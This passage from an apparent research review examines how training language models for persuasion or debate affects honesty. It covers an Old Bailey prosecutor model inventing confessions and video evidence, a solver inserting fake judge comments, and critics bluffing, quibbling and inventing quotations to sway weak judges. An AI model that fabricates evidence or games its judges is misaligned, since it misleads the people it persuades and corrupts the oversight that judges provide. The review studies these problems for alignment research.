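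Dropping the division doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the variants on school mathematics problems, with a model of about one billion parameters. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, and the standard version reached 52.6%. The difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

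## What happens when one model is trained to persuade

Some experiments reward a model only for changing a listener's mind, whereas the persuasive errors in the study by Wen and colleagues were a side effect of training on approval. As in consultancy, nobody argues the other side in these experiments.

### A prosecutor paid by the juror's belief

In Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, one language model plays the prosecutor in a criminal trial and another plays the juror. The cases come from London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913, and each has a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor reads the list and argues for conviction over three rounds. The juror never sees the list, but replies after each round with a probability of guilt. The reward is

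μ₃ − μ₀

plus a small bonus for following the required format, where μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in the defendant's guilt and μ₃ is the belief after the third round. The prosecutor argues for conviction in every case, and the reward does not depend on whether the defendant was guilty.

The researchers trained models to act as prosecutors on 1,121 cases and tested them on 100 others. Before training, a model with four billion parameters (Qwen3-4B) raised a stubborn juror's belief in guilt from 10% to 59% on average. After 100 training steps, it raised it to 96%. For a model twice the size, the increase grew from 37 to 86 percentage points. Over the same training, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six, even though the prompt told the prosecutor to be honest. The researchers counted a claim as fabricated if it stated a specific, checkable fact, such as a named witness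 or a document, that was not on the evidence list.

In one transcript, for example, two men are on trial for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, which a constable found under a bed in their lodgings. After the first round, the juror puts the probability of guilt at 45% and objects that there is no eyewitness or confession. In its private reasoning, the trained model identifies these as the gaps to fill. It then presents a handwritten note in which one defendant confesses, along with surveillance video from a pub, and writes that the evidence "strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%".

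### Why the stubborn juror made things worse

Qwen3-4B used false information in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror, whose belief started at 50%, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn juror. The prosecutor has more to gain with a stubborn juror, whose belief can rise by 90 percentage points instead of 50. The researchers had also told this juror to demand overwhelming, corroborated proof. A prosecutor with little real evidence soon runs out and can then meet that demand only by inventing more.

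Scepticism about the facts might have protected the juror, but the researchers told both jurors that the prosecutor might leave evidence out and that whatever the prosecutor revealed was "always true". The juror could therefore doubt an inference but had no reason to doubt a stated fact, such as a confession.

The juror's catch rate for fabrications was low because it lacked information, not ability. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, could pick out the invented claims when it audited the transcripts with the evidence list. People who reviewed its audit verdicts on 30 games agreed with 95% of them.

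Both trained models also fabricated substantially more in two tasks they had not trained on, and the larger one more than doubled its number of fabrications. In one task, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house with five known features. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient using five claims known to be true or false. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the trials showed the same general pattern as the two smaller models.

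### Whether the model recognises its own inventions

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the prosecutors were lying or had lost track of the evidence. They extracted 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim was true. In one version, the model saw the case and the evidence list and answered a plain question. In the other, the judge interrupted the model mid-trial and required a truthful answer.

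When judging the same set of fabricated claims, the models wrongly accepted more of them as training went on. They made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor than when not. Yet the fabrications became cruder; a model from any given stage of training found later ones easier to spot. The researchers conclude that some fabrication is honest confusion.

The test supports that conclusion only weakly. Every claim in it was false, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" would have shown the same decline. A model trained to persuade a court may also keep advocating when the judge asks it a question, which could explain the extra errors it made in the role.

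A further experiment suggests that teaching models to recognize fabricated claims does little to reduce their use of forbidden tactics. The researchers trained models to tell fabricated claims from real evidence while the models were also learning to persuade. The models became almost perfect at telling them apart but used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

### What reduced the fabrication

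The researchers listed 11 forbidden tactics, including inventing evidence, distorting it, making threats and misstating the burden of proof. Before training, describing these tactics in the prompt reduced their use by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. Fine-tuning on example arguments without the tactics reduced it further. Both effects faded once the models were trained on the juror's belief alone. In one transcript, the model's reasoning includes a plan to make no false claims, but the model then presents a letter that does not exist.

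Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic the auditor found in a game, and trained for 200 steps. The table shows the changes under this penalty, with and without earlier fine-tuning on clean arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini. All the models had the list of tactics in their prompt.

| Training | Forbidden tactics per game (4B, 8B) | Belief shift (4B, 8B) |
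|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| Clean examples, then penalty | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

The models still became more persuasive, but by much less than in the original runs, where the belief shift grew by 76% for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger. Combining clean examples with a penalty brought these small models to about the same trade-off as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

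Most of the improvement came from a reduction in tactics that pressure the juror, while false and distorted evidence proved harder to remove. This may be partly because the penalty depends on whether a tactic appears in a game, not how often, so a prosecutor who has invented one witness gets no further penalty for inventing a second. The penalty also requires an auditor with a complete list of the true evidence, which few real conversations have.

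### Political conversations with real people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, usually talked to a model that was trying to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The positions covered 707 issues. The researchers then had an AI system with web search check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its accuracy scores correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

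One method for making models more persuasive used a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the listener. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the persuading model's weights. Another method was to fine-tune models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

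| Change | Effect on opinion (points) | Effect on share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Newer GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of older (August 2024) | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling the largest Llama model to use made-up information | −0.73 | −2.51 |

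The effects on opinion in the second and last rows could be due to chance. For the Llama models, selecting for persuasion lowered accuracy by about as much as it increased opinion change. On commercial models, the same selection raised persuasion by only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because the 12 or more drafts to choose from were too similar. The two versions of GPT-4o differ in ways that only OpenAI knows, so the result in the third row cannot be attributed to training for persuasion.

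The models persuaded people best when they made many factual claims. Of eight instructions the researchers gave them, the most effective was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. When told to provide facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and 62% of them were rated accurate instead of 78%.

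Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it. Across their experimental conditions, models that made more false claims were no more persuasive once the total number of claims was taken into account. Their direct test, in the last row of the table, also supports this view, but telling the model to make things up hardly changed how much it made up.

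This seems to conflict with the Old Bailey results, where false information was among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger belief shift. The number of true facts available may explain the difference. A prosecutor with seven items of evidence who wants an eighth must invent it, whereas a model arguing about housing policy has many true facts to draw on and makes errors when it produces claims in bulk. The results are still similar when measured by the total number of false claims. In the most persuasive conditions, a conversation contained about 22 claims, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate, compared with fewer than one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

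### Sales, votes and attention

El and Zou rewarded their models for being chosen over a rival message rather than for a measured change in belief. A model wrote two sales pitches for a product, two statements for an election candidate or two posts about a news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty listeners, who compared the two messages without seeing the source material. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the message that the majority chose. In a second version, whose results are in the table, the model also learned to predict the listeners' comments. They tested each model on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories.

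| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading content, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% to 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% |

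In their abstract, El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation (fifth row), which is correct but amounts to about 32 more posts in 1,024. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing (second row) amounts to about three more pitches, and repeated runs of the same check varied by more than that. They pair the 14% rise with a 6.3% increase in sales, but that increase came from the other training method. In the last row, disinformation fell even though the model became more appealing.

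When the researchers described the listeners by age, income and education instead of by biography, misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric rose again on average. Election disinformation did not rise, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The trained Llama model's gain in appeal carried over to people, who preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

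These effects are far smaller than those in the Old Bailey trials. El and Zou chose between only two drafts and fine-tuned once on the winners, while Wei and colleagues trained for 100 steps on a reward that the model could raise directly by fabricating. The fabrications were also milder. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and one post turned "at least 78" deaths into 80.

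### Persuaders who seemed to become more careful

Cheng and You (2025) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, writing that training taught their model to include more information and more calibration. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,700 examples to argue for claims from debate websites and similar sources. The listener, a larger Llama model, rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7, and the reward was the increase in that rating.

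The evidence for this comes from example transcripts. In one, about the claim that ice melts when heated, the untrained model says science supports the claim, and the listener stays neutral. One trained version gives the melting point and the conditions that define it, and the listener begins to agree. In another example, about banning smartphones for children, the untrained model says alternatives "will be" more effective, while a trained version concedes the harms and says a ban "may not be" the best solution.

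Cheng and You did not measure calibration or check the facts. In the ice example, a second trained version wrongly wrote that the melting point rises as the ice heats up. The version that described melting correctly cited two studies by author and year in the smartphone example, where the untrained model cited none. The first thing to check would be whether those studies exist and support the argument, since an invented study would also look like more information.

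The listeners in the two experiments differed somewhat. Cheng and You told their listener that it was not easily manipulated and that the speaker had designed the message to influence it. They also said that the speaker used information objectively, so this listener, like the other one, had reason to trust the facts. Neither listener could look anything up.

Cheng and You's work is based on the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which shows how much would change if the listener were more suspicious. Suppose 10 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a juror convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who knows the truth could present a strong case against all 10 guilty defendants and 10 innocent ones. A juror who knows this policy would think each of those 20 has a 50% chance of being guilty and the other 80 have none. The prosecutor gets 20 convictions instead of none, but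 the juror's average estimate of guilt across all 100 defendants is still 10%.

In general, a persuader can't raise the average belief of a listener who starts with accurate beliefs, reasons perfectly and knows the persuader's policy. If the reward were the change in belief, it would average zero with such a listener, so fabrication would earn nothing. But the stubborn juror's average belief in guilt rose from 10% to 96%. Most of that reward came from misplaced trust, unless nearly all the defendants were guilty and 10% was far too low to start with.

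Cheng and You's training also improved persuasiveness much less. Over three rounds, the average gain in support rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the seven-point scale. That increase is about 3% of the scale's range, compared with 37% for Qwen3-4B and the stubborn juror. Their model had barely learned to exploit its listener, so it may not yet have learned to deceive it. The two results also may not conflict, because only Wei and colleagues had a list of the true evidence to check claims against.

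### Confidence and the choice of claim

A count of false claims does not measure calibration, because a persuader can hedge a fabricated claim or sound too certain about an accurate one. Wei and colleagues' auditor was designed to exclude statements such as "guilt is 90% likely" from its count of fabrications. None of the four studies compared how sure a persuader sounded with how often it was right.

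The Old Bailey experiment comes closest to answering this question. The three tactics that grew most in training were false information, misrepresentation (which includes presenting tentative evidence as a definite finding) and "belief coercion" (which includes telling the juror what probability of guilt to adopt). The last two were also among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger belief shift. This suggests that training rewarded overclaiming, but the auditor flagged a stated probability whether or not the evidence justified it, and misrepresentation also covers plain misquotation. A better test would show a second juror all the evidence and compare that juror's estimate of the probability of guilt with the one the prosecutor asserts.

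The studies also provide little evidence about contrarian claims, because the researchers assigned each model a side, a product, a candidate or a story. If a model could choose what to argue, rewarding it for changing beliefs would create a different incentive from rewarding it for approval, because agreeing with listeners often wins their approval without changing their minds. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that silt ruined the medieval port and a 30% chance that the toll did. Arguing for silt can raise the reader's belief in that explanation by at most 30 percentage points, while arguing for the toll can raise belief in it by up to 70.

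Whether the model would argue for the toll depends on how easily the reader can be persuaded. In the British experiments, people who initially disagreed with a position shifted by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants, which would favour contradicting the listener. But Cheng and You found that their listener generally shifted more on claims in which it already had medium or high confidence. With a listener like that, the model might do better to argue for silt.

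## Whether an opponent in debate makes overstatement costly

The prosecutor in the Old Bailey experiment could invent a confession because no defence lawyer was there to challenge it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models against an opponent that challenges their claims. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides who won. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model that overstates its case gives its opponent an easy way to win, so training should make it more careful.

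### How an opponent can find an error for the judge

Suppose Alice claims that there are exactly 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a million. Irving and colleagues describe how her opponent, Bob, can still expose the claim. Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half, and after about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

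With perfect players, the same kind of argument lets a judge with little computing time settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But this works only because Alice commits to exact numbers, Bob knows which are wrong, and the judge can check the last step.

A small experiment in the same paper shows that a lie is harder to refute when the liar doesn't have to say exactly what it is. A judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time.

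The liar also could not misreport a pixel. Irving and colleagues note that debating how a coin landed is not useful if nobody ever reveals the coin.

They also list ways the judge could fail. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and may not follow an objection that uses unfamiliar concepts. The players must be about equally strong, or the stronger one can tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Using two copies of one model helps, but training could still cycle between honesty and lying. Once both copies are honest, they may forget how to expose lies, and lying would then become a winning strategy again.

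Some good arguments combine many pieces of weak evidence, and an opponent could unfairly attack each piece for being weak. To prevent this, Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to say how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only for being overstated. In the port example, Bob could attack "the toll ruined the port" by citing the evidence for silt, but he would have little to say against "there is a 30% chance that the toll ruined the port". They warn that people often find arguments built from many pieces of weak evidence hard to judge.

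Rewarding a debater only for winning gives it a reason to gamble when it is losing, as a losing Go player does by starting a large fight. Suppose a debater's sober argument always loses by 0.2 points on the judge's scale. A wild claim wins by 0.2 points 20% of the time, and otherwise the opponent exposes it and wins by a full point. If only winning counts, the wild claim is better. If the reward is the margin, the sober argument is much better, because it averages −0.2 while the wild claim averages −0.76. Irving and colleagues propose rewarding the margin for this reason, though it requires more information from the judge.

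### The critic's incentive to object

In the original game, both players may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Several later experiments instead pair a solver with a critic. In the version described in the first section, the critic earns 1 − r when the solver earns r.

This gives the critic a reason to object to correct answers. Suppose r is the share of eight votes by the judge, and the judge would accept a correct answer every time if the critic confirmed it. Confirming it earns the critic nothing, but a quibble about the question's wording earns 0.125 if it wins one vote. A false objection is penalized no more than an honest confirmation, so the critic should always object. Similarly, the second expert in Effinger and Polborn's model can gain by opposing the first whatever her own evidence shows. An objection by itself then gives the judge no information.

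The earlier arithmetic of missed errors can include such a critic. Suppose that, after reading the critique, the judge rejects a false claim with probability q and a true one with probability f. If a claim has probability p of being true, the judge accepts it with probability

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(q − f)

The benefit of making a claim more likely to be true is proportional to q − f, so a critic discourages risky claims only by making the judge better at telling true claims from false ones. The table applies this to the earlier plain and surprising claims, which have a 90% and a 30% chance of being true, respectively. The rejection rates are invented. The last column shows how many times as much reward an accepted surprising claim must earn as an accepted plain one to be worth making.

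| | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Plain claim accepted | Surprising claim accepted | Break-even worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 25% | 0% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 1.18 |
| Critic who exposes real errors | 75% | 0% | 92.5% | 47.5% | 1.95 |
| Critic who also defeats some true claims | 75% | 30% | 65.5% | 38.5% | 1.70 |
| Critic who is equally persuasive against all claims | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |

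With the last critic, the judge accepts few claims of any kind, but bold claims put a model at less of a disadvantage than they would with no critic. A low approval rate therefore doesn't prove that debate is making a model careful.

### The first experiments

Experiments with human debaters gave mixed results, but in 2024 Khan and colleagues found that when language models debated, judges were more accurate than with consultancy, and that the advantage grew with the debaters' ability. However, their judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues found a similar advantage in reading comprehension but not in other kinds of task. In the reading tasks, the debaters could see a story that the judge could not, so debate may have helped more by passing on evidence than by exposing errors.

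Neither of those studies trained the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a small Llama model to debate. Each debater defended an assigned answer to a question about a story, using quotations that the system verified as accurate. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts, partly because the original model had agreed with an untrained consultant 72% of the time.

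Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training consultants, who argue without an opponent, made them more convincing but left the judge no more accurate. Debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story after training, while consultants seemed to quote less. In the trained consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated what they had quoted in the first. Their skill also carried over less well to another judge. Apparently, debaters learned to bring evidence by having to win against an opponent, while consultants learned habits that suited one particular judge.

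However, refutation seems to have contributed little to debate's advantage. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with a single consultant. When the judge read two consultants who argued for opposite answers and never saw each other's speeches, it was right 75% of the time. One-turn debates, in which neither side could reply to the other, worked as well as two-turn debates. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting the judge compare two cases. Comparison could still discourage overstatement, since a bare assertion looks weaker beside a well-supported one, but Irving and colleagues had a different mechanism in mind.

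### Training Gemini against a critic

The fullest test so far is an August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the fixed judge. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The model being trained started with slightly lower accuracy than the judge and soon passed it.

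| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Approval of the judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Approval of the judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Ground truth | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on correct answers. The two-point difference is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several answers to the same problem as independent. They put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak and kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it helps if training past that point does little harm.

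Without a critic, the solver learned to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also inserted fake comments from the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not develop the same set of tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

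This is the most direct sign that an opponent can keep an overbearing style from succeeding. It comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts, and the researchers did not measure the solver's calibration. Calling a problem flawed is also the closest this experiment comes to a contrarian claim, because the solver was told that every problem had a solution. The critic made such claims less of a problem, but they still occurred.

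### What the critic learned

As one would expect from the arithmetic of its reward, the critic learned to concede less. It was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic instructed to attack. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble about ambiguities, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes but sometimes won a few, which made quibbling worthwhile because the reward was the share of votes. A reward based on the majority verdict might have discouraged quibbling, though the researchers did not report testing that.

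In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think without such limits, debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge by default. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

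A weaker judge led to worse behaviour. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and restricted it to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied on bluffs, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. It put its accusations in bold type and capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a single critique, but the solver also used capitals and accusations in its reply. The weak judge did not stop either player from overstating its case, although the solver's first answers still improved.

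True objections don't always persuade the judge either. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking a solution or defending it. The critic improved slowly, even though a critic trained only to mark solutions right or wrong learned to do so. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn what would convince it.

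Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which a critic won with spurious objections. The solver's answers to mathematics problems became more accurate, while the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Both can happen at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that a critic's accusations cut the acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct answers and from 60% to 10% for wrong ones. Correct answers still earn more reward, so the solver still has a reason to be right. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems before training.

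Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about judges' mistakes in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, a theoretical paper on debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from one verdict at a time. They construct problems that a learner could master after d mistakes if every verdict were correct. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to d times k. With ordinary labelled examples, each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run. They also give a case in which two opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while two cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These are worst cases, so they don't show what usually happens.

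### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to predict which judges a critic would help. They did not train any models. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it (the critic) agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, only the proposer argued. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions.

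| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve alone | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 |

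The last two changes could be due to chance. A simpler prompt halved the gain for the third pair, to 7.3 points.

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Those judges checked less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds mathematics problems, describes the condition for benefiting as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

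Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. The rate of these wrong approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In the earlier arithmetic, q rose and f hardly changed, a combination that penalizes overstatement. However, these critics were free to agree, and nobody had trained them to win. Kenton and colleagues' critic stopped conceding once it was rewarded for the solver's failures, so the low rate of false objections might not last through training.

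The first critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further exchanges added nothing measurable, as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment. A critic may therefore need only one chance to speak, at least when its objections are honest. Replies seem to matter more when the objections are dishonest, since the weak judge in the Gemini experiment needed the solver's reply to recognize the critic's bluffs.

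### Debaters' confidence in themselves

The available evidence suggests that models become more sure of themselves as they debate an opponent. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates on public policy among ten models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning. Since exactly one side wins, the two sides' estimates should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with an estimate of at least 75%.

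Prasad and Nguyen overstate this last result when they call it a logical impossibility. Each model gave its estimate before seeing the other's latest speech, so two well-calibrated debaters could occasionally both feel confident. They could not both be confident on average, though, and the average estimate was 33 points too high by the end. Models' confidence also rose when they debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their estimates rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

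The human debaters studied by Schwardmann and colleagues also stayed confident in their side after hearing the opposition for an hour. Nothing depended on the accuracy of the models' estimates, and the experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show that debate training produces overconfidence. The models were also estimating their chances of winning, and a debater might expect to win with a claim it considers false. The models date from early 2025 or earlier. Still, the experiment shows that hearing objections does not by itself make a model less confident.

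### Arguing for what the judge believes

When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose outlook clashed with a model's own belief, the models tended to choose the judge's side. Having an opponent did not reliably prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned their beliefs more often without an opponent, but the two GPT models did so more often with one.

The models did win more debates when they defended what they believed, which Carro and colleagues interpret as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters' sincere positions. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, played no character and was told to be objective, yet it chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time across different debaters, so its own opinions evidently mattered. Debaters with similar training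 might share those opinions, which would help them win when sincere.

A second AI judge then compared arguments the same model had made for and against its belief, without knowing which was which. It found the insincere arguments clearer and more relevant, and they tended to include more evidence and more attacks on the other side. So a model can argue well for a position it doesn't hold, and a judge who rewards the quality of individual arguments might encourage it to. In debates where the models spoke in turn, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second, which in the simplest kind of debate training is the critic.

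### People judging disputed claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 that scientists had checked. The subject is more politically divisive than mathematics, and its answers are less definite. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judged some claims after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, and other claims after talking to a single copy, which argued for the truth only about half the time. In both setups, GPT-4o could cite sources.

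After debates, people were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2% beforehand. After consultancy, they were right 60.0% of the time, slightly less often than before. Debate also improved the match between confidence and accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 (lower is better). But that is only slightly better than the 0.25 someone would score by answering every question with 50% confidence.

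The results for people with mainstream views show how an opponent changes the effect of a claim that contradicts what the listener believes. The table gives the share who changed their answer, calculated from the researchers' figures.

| | Judge was right at first | Judge was wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant arguing against the judge's answer | 61% | 78% |
| Debate between both sides | 13% | 43% |

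A lone consultant talked most people out of their answer, whether or not it was correct. With an opponent present, false challenges to people's answers rarely succeeded. True challenges also succeeded less often, so an opponent makes it harder to correct people as well as to mislead them. But a true challenge was more than three times as likely to succeed as a false one in debate, compared with only about 1.3 times as likely without an opponent. Rewarding a model for changing minds would therefore favor true challenges more strongly in debate.

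Sceptics benefited less. They were right 69.0% of the time after debates and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment involved no training, and the debaters had real sources. A debater trained against these judges might learn to exploit them, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did.

### Selecting for victory

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) introduces DebateQD, a method that selects prompts for persuasiveness without changing a model's weights. It starts with 35 prompts, each describing a debating strategy, from seven families such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. The prompts compete in debates about stories that the judge can't read. In each of 20 generations, the method discards the worst half of each family and has a language model write variations on the rest. A second version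 instead selects pairs of prompts that help the judge find the right answer.

Prompts selected for winning carried over better to new questions. The gap between their accuracy on the questions used for selection and on new ones was up to 13.94% smaller, and their accuracy on new questions was as good or better. In one run, prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts when both sides used them, with a correlation of 0.89. This may make the method look better than it is, because the correlation covers every family of prompts, including one that the researchers deliberately developed to argue badly. Prompts that do badly on both measures would raise the correlation.

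In an example run with 100 questions, rational strategies were the most successful for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. That could be noise, or it could mean that honest argument is easier to discover but deception wins once selection has had time to refine it. The high correlation doesn't rule out the second explanation, because it comes from debates in which both sides used the same strategy. The judge may still choose correctly if two equally deceptive debaters cancel each other out, but that wouldn't show what happens when a deceptive debater meets an honest one.

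### Which overstatements survive an opponent

None of these experiments compared how confidently a model worded its claims before and after debate training, so any account of which overstatements survive is partly inference.

An opponent is most likely to catch a specific error that the judge can confirm once somebody points it out. In Elasky and colleagues' Gemini experiment, critics found skipped steps and copying mistakes, and judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Invented evidence should be just as easy to catch if the opponent can see the real evidence. If Alice cites a harbour record that doesn't exist, Bob can ask to see it. A defence lawyer with the evidence list would probably have stopped many of the Old Bailey prosecutor's fabrications, though Wei and colleagues did not test this.

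Vague claims give an opponent less to attack. In the digit experiment, the liar did much better when it did not have to name a false digit. Similarly, if Alice says "changing economic conditions ruined the port", she can later say she meant the toll, the silt or anything else, depending on what Bob says. Bob can object that her claim is vague, but whether that wins him the debate depends on the judge's instructions. Judges who voted only on whether an answer was correct would have no reason to penalise vagueness. Training against a critic might therefore teach a model to make vague claims instead of bold, false ones.

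Claims that nobody can test are similar to the hidden coin. If no records of the port's trade survive, Bob can't show that the toll was harmless, and Alice can't show that it wasn't. The judge will fall back on prior beliefs or style. Irving and colleagues would let Bob win by arguing that nobody can know. That works only if the judge rewards well-founded admissions of ignorance, but if the judge rewards them too readily, every debate will end with someone winning by arguing that nobody can know.

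Debate will probably also miss errors that both players share. Two copies of a model have learned from the same data, so if the model wrongly believes that the toll was introduced in 1340, the critic is unlikely to question the date. This is an extreme case of Elasky and colleagues' condition, since a critic who makes the same mistakes as the solver cannot help the judge. A false claim that the judge already believes would be nearly as safe for the solver, even if the critic knew it was false.

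Another kind of overconfidence may survive even if the opponent and the judge are excellent. The judge in the Gemini experiment voted only on the final answer, so a model trained this way would learn to blame the silt every time, as it would with an answer key. The opponent can keep the toll theory from winning, but the model would learn to say "70%" only if the judge also assessed its stated probability.

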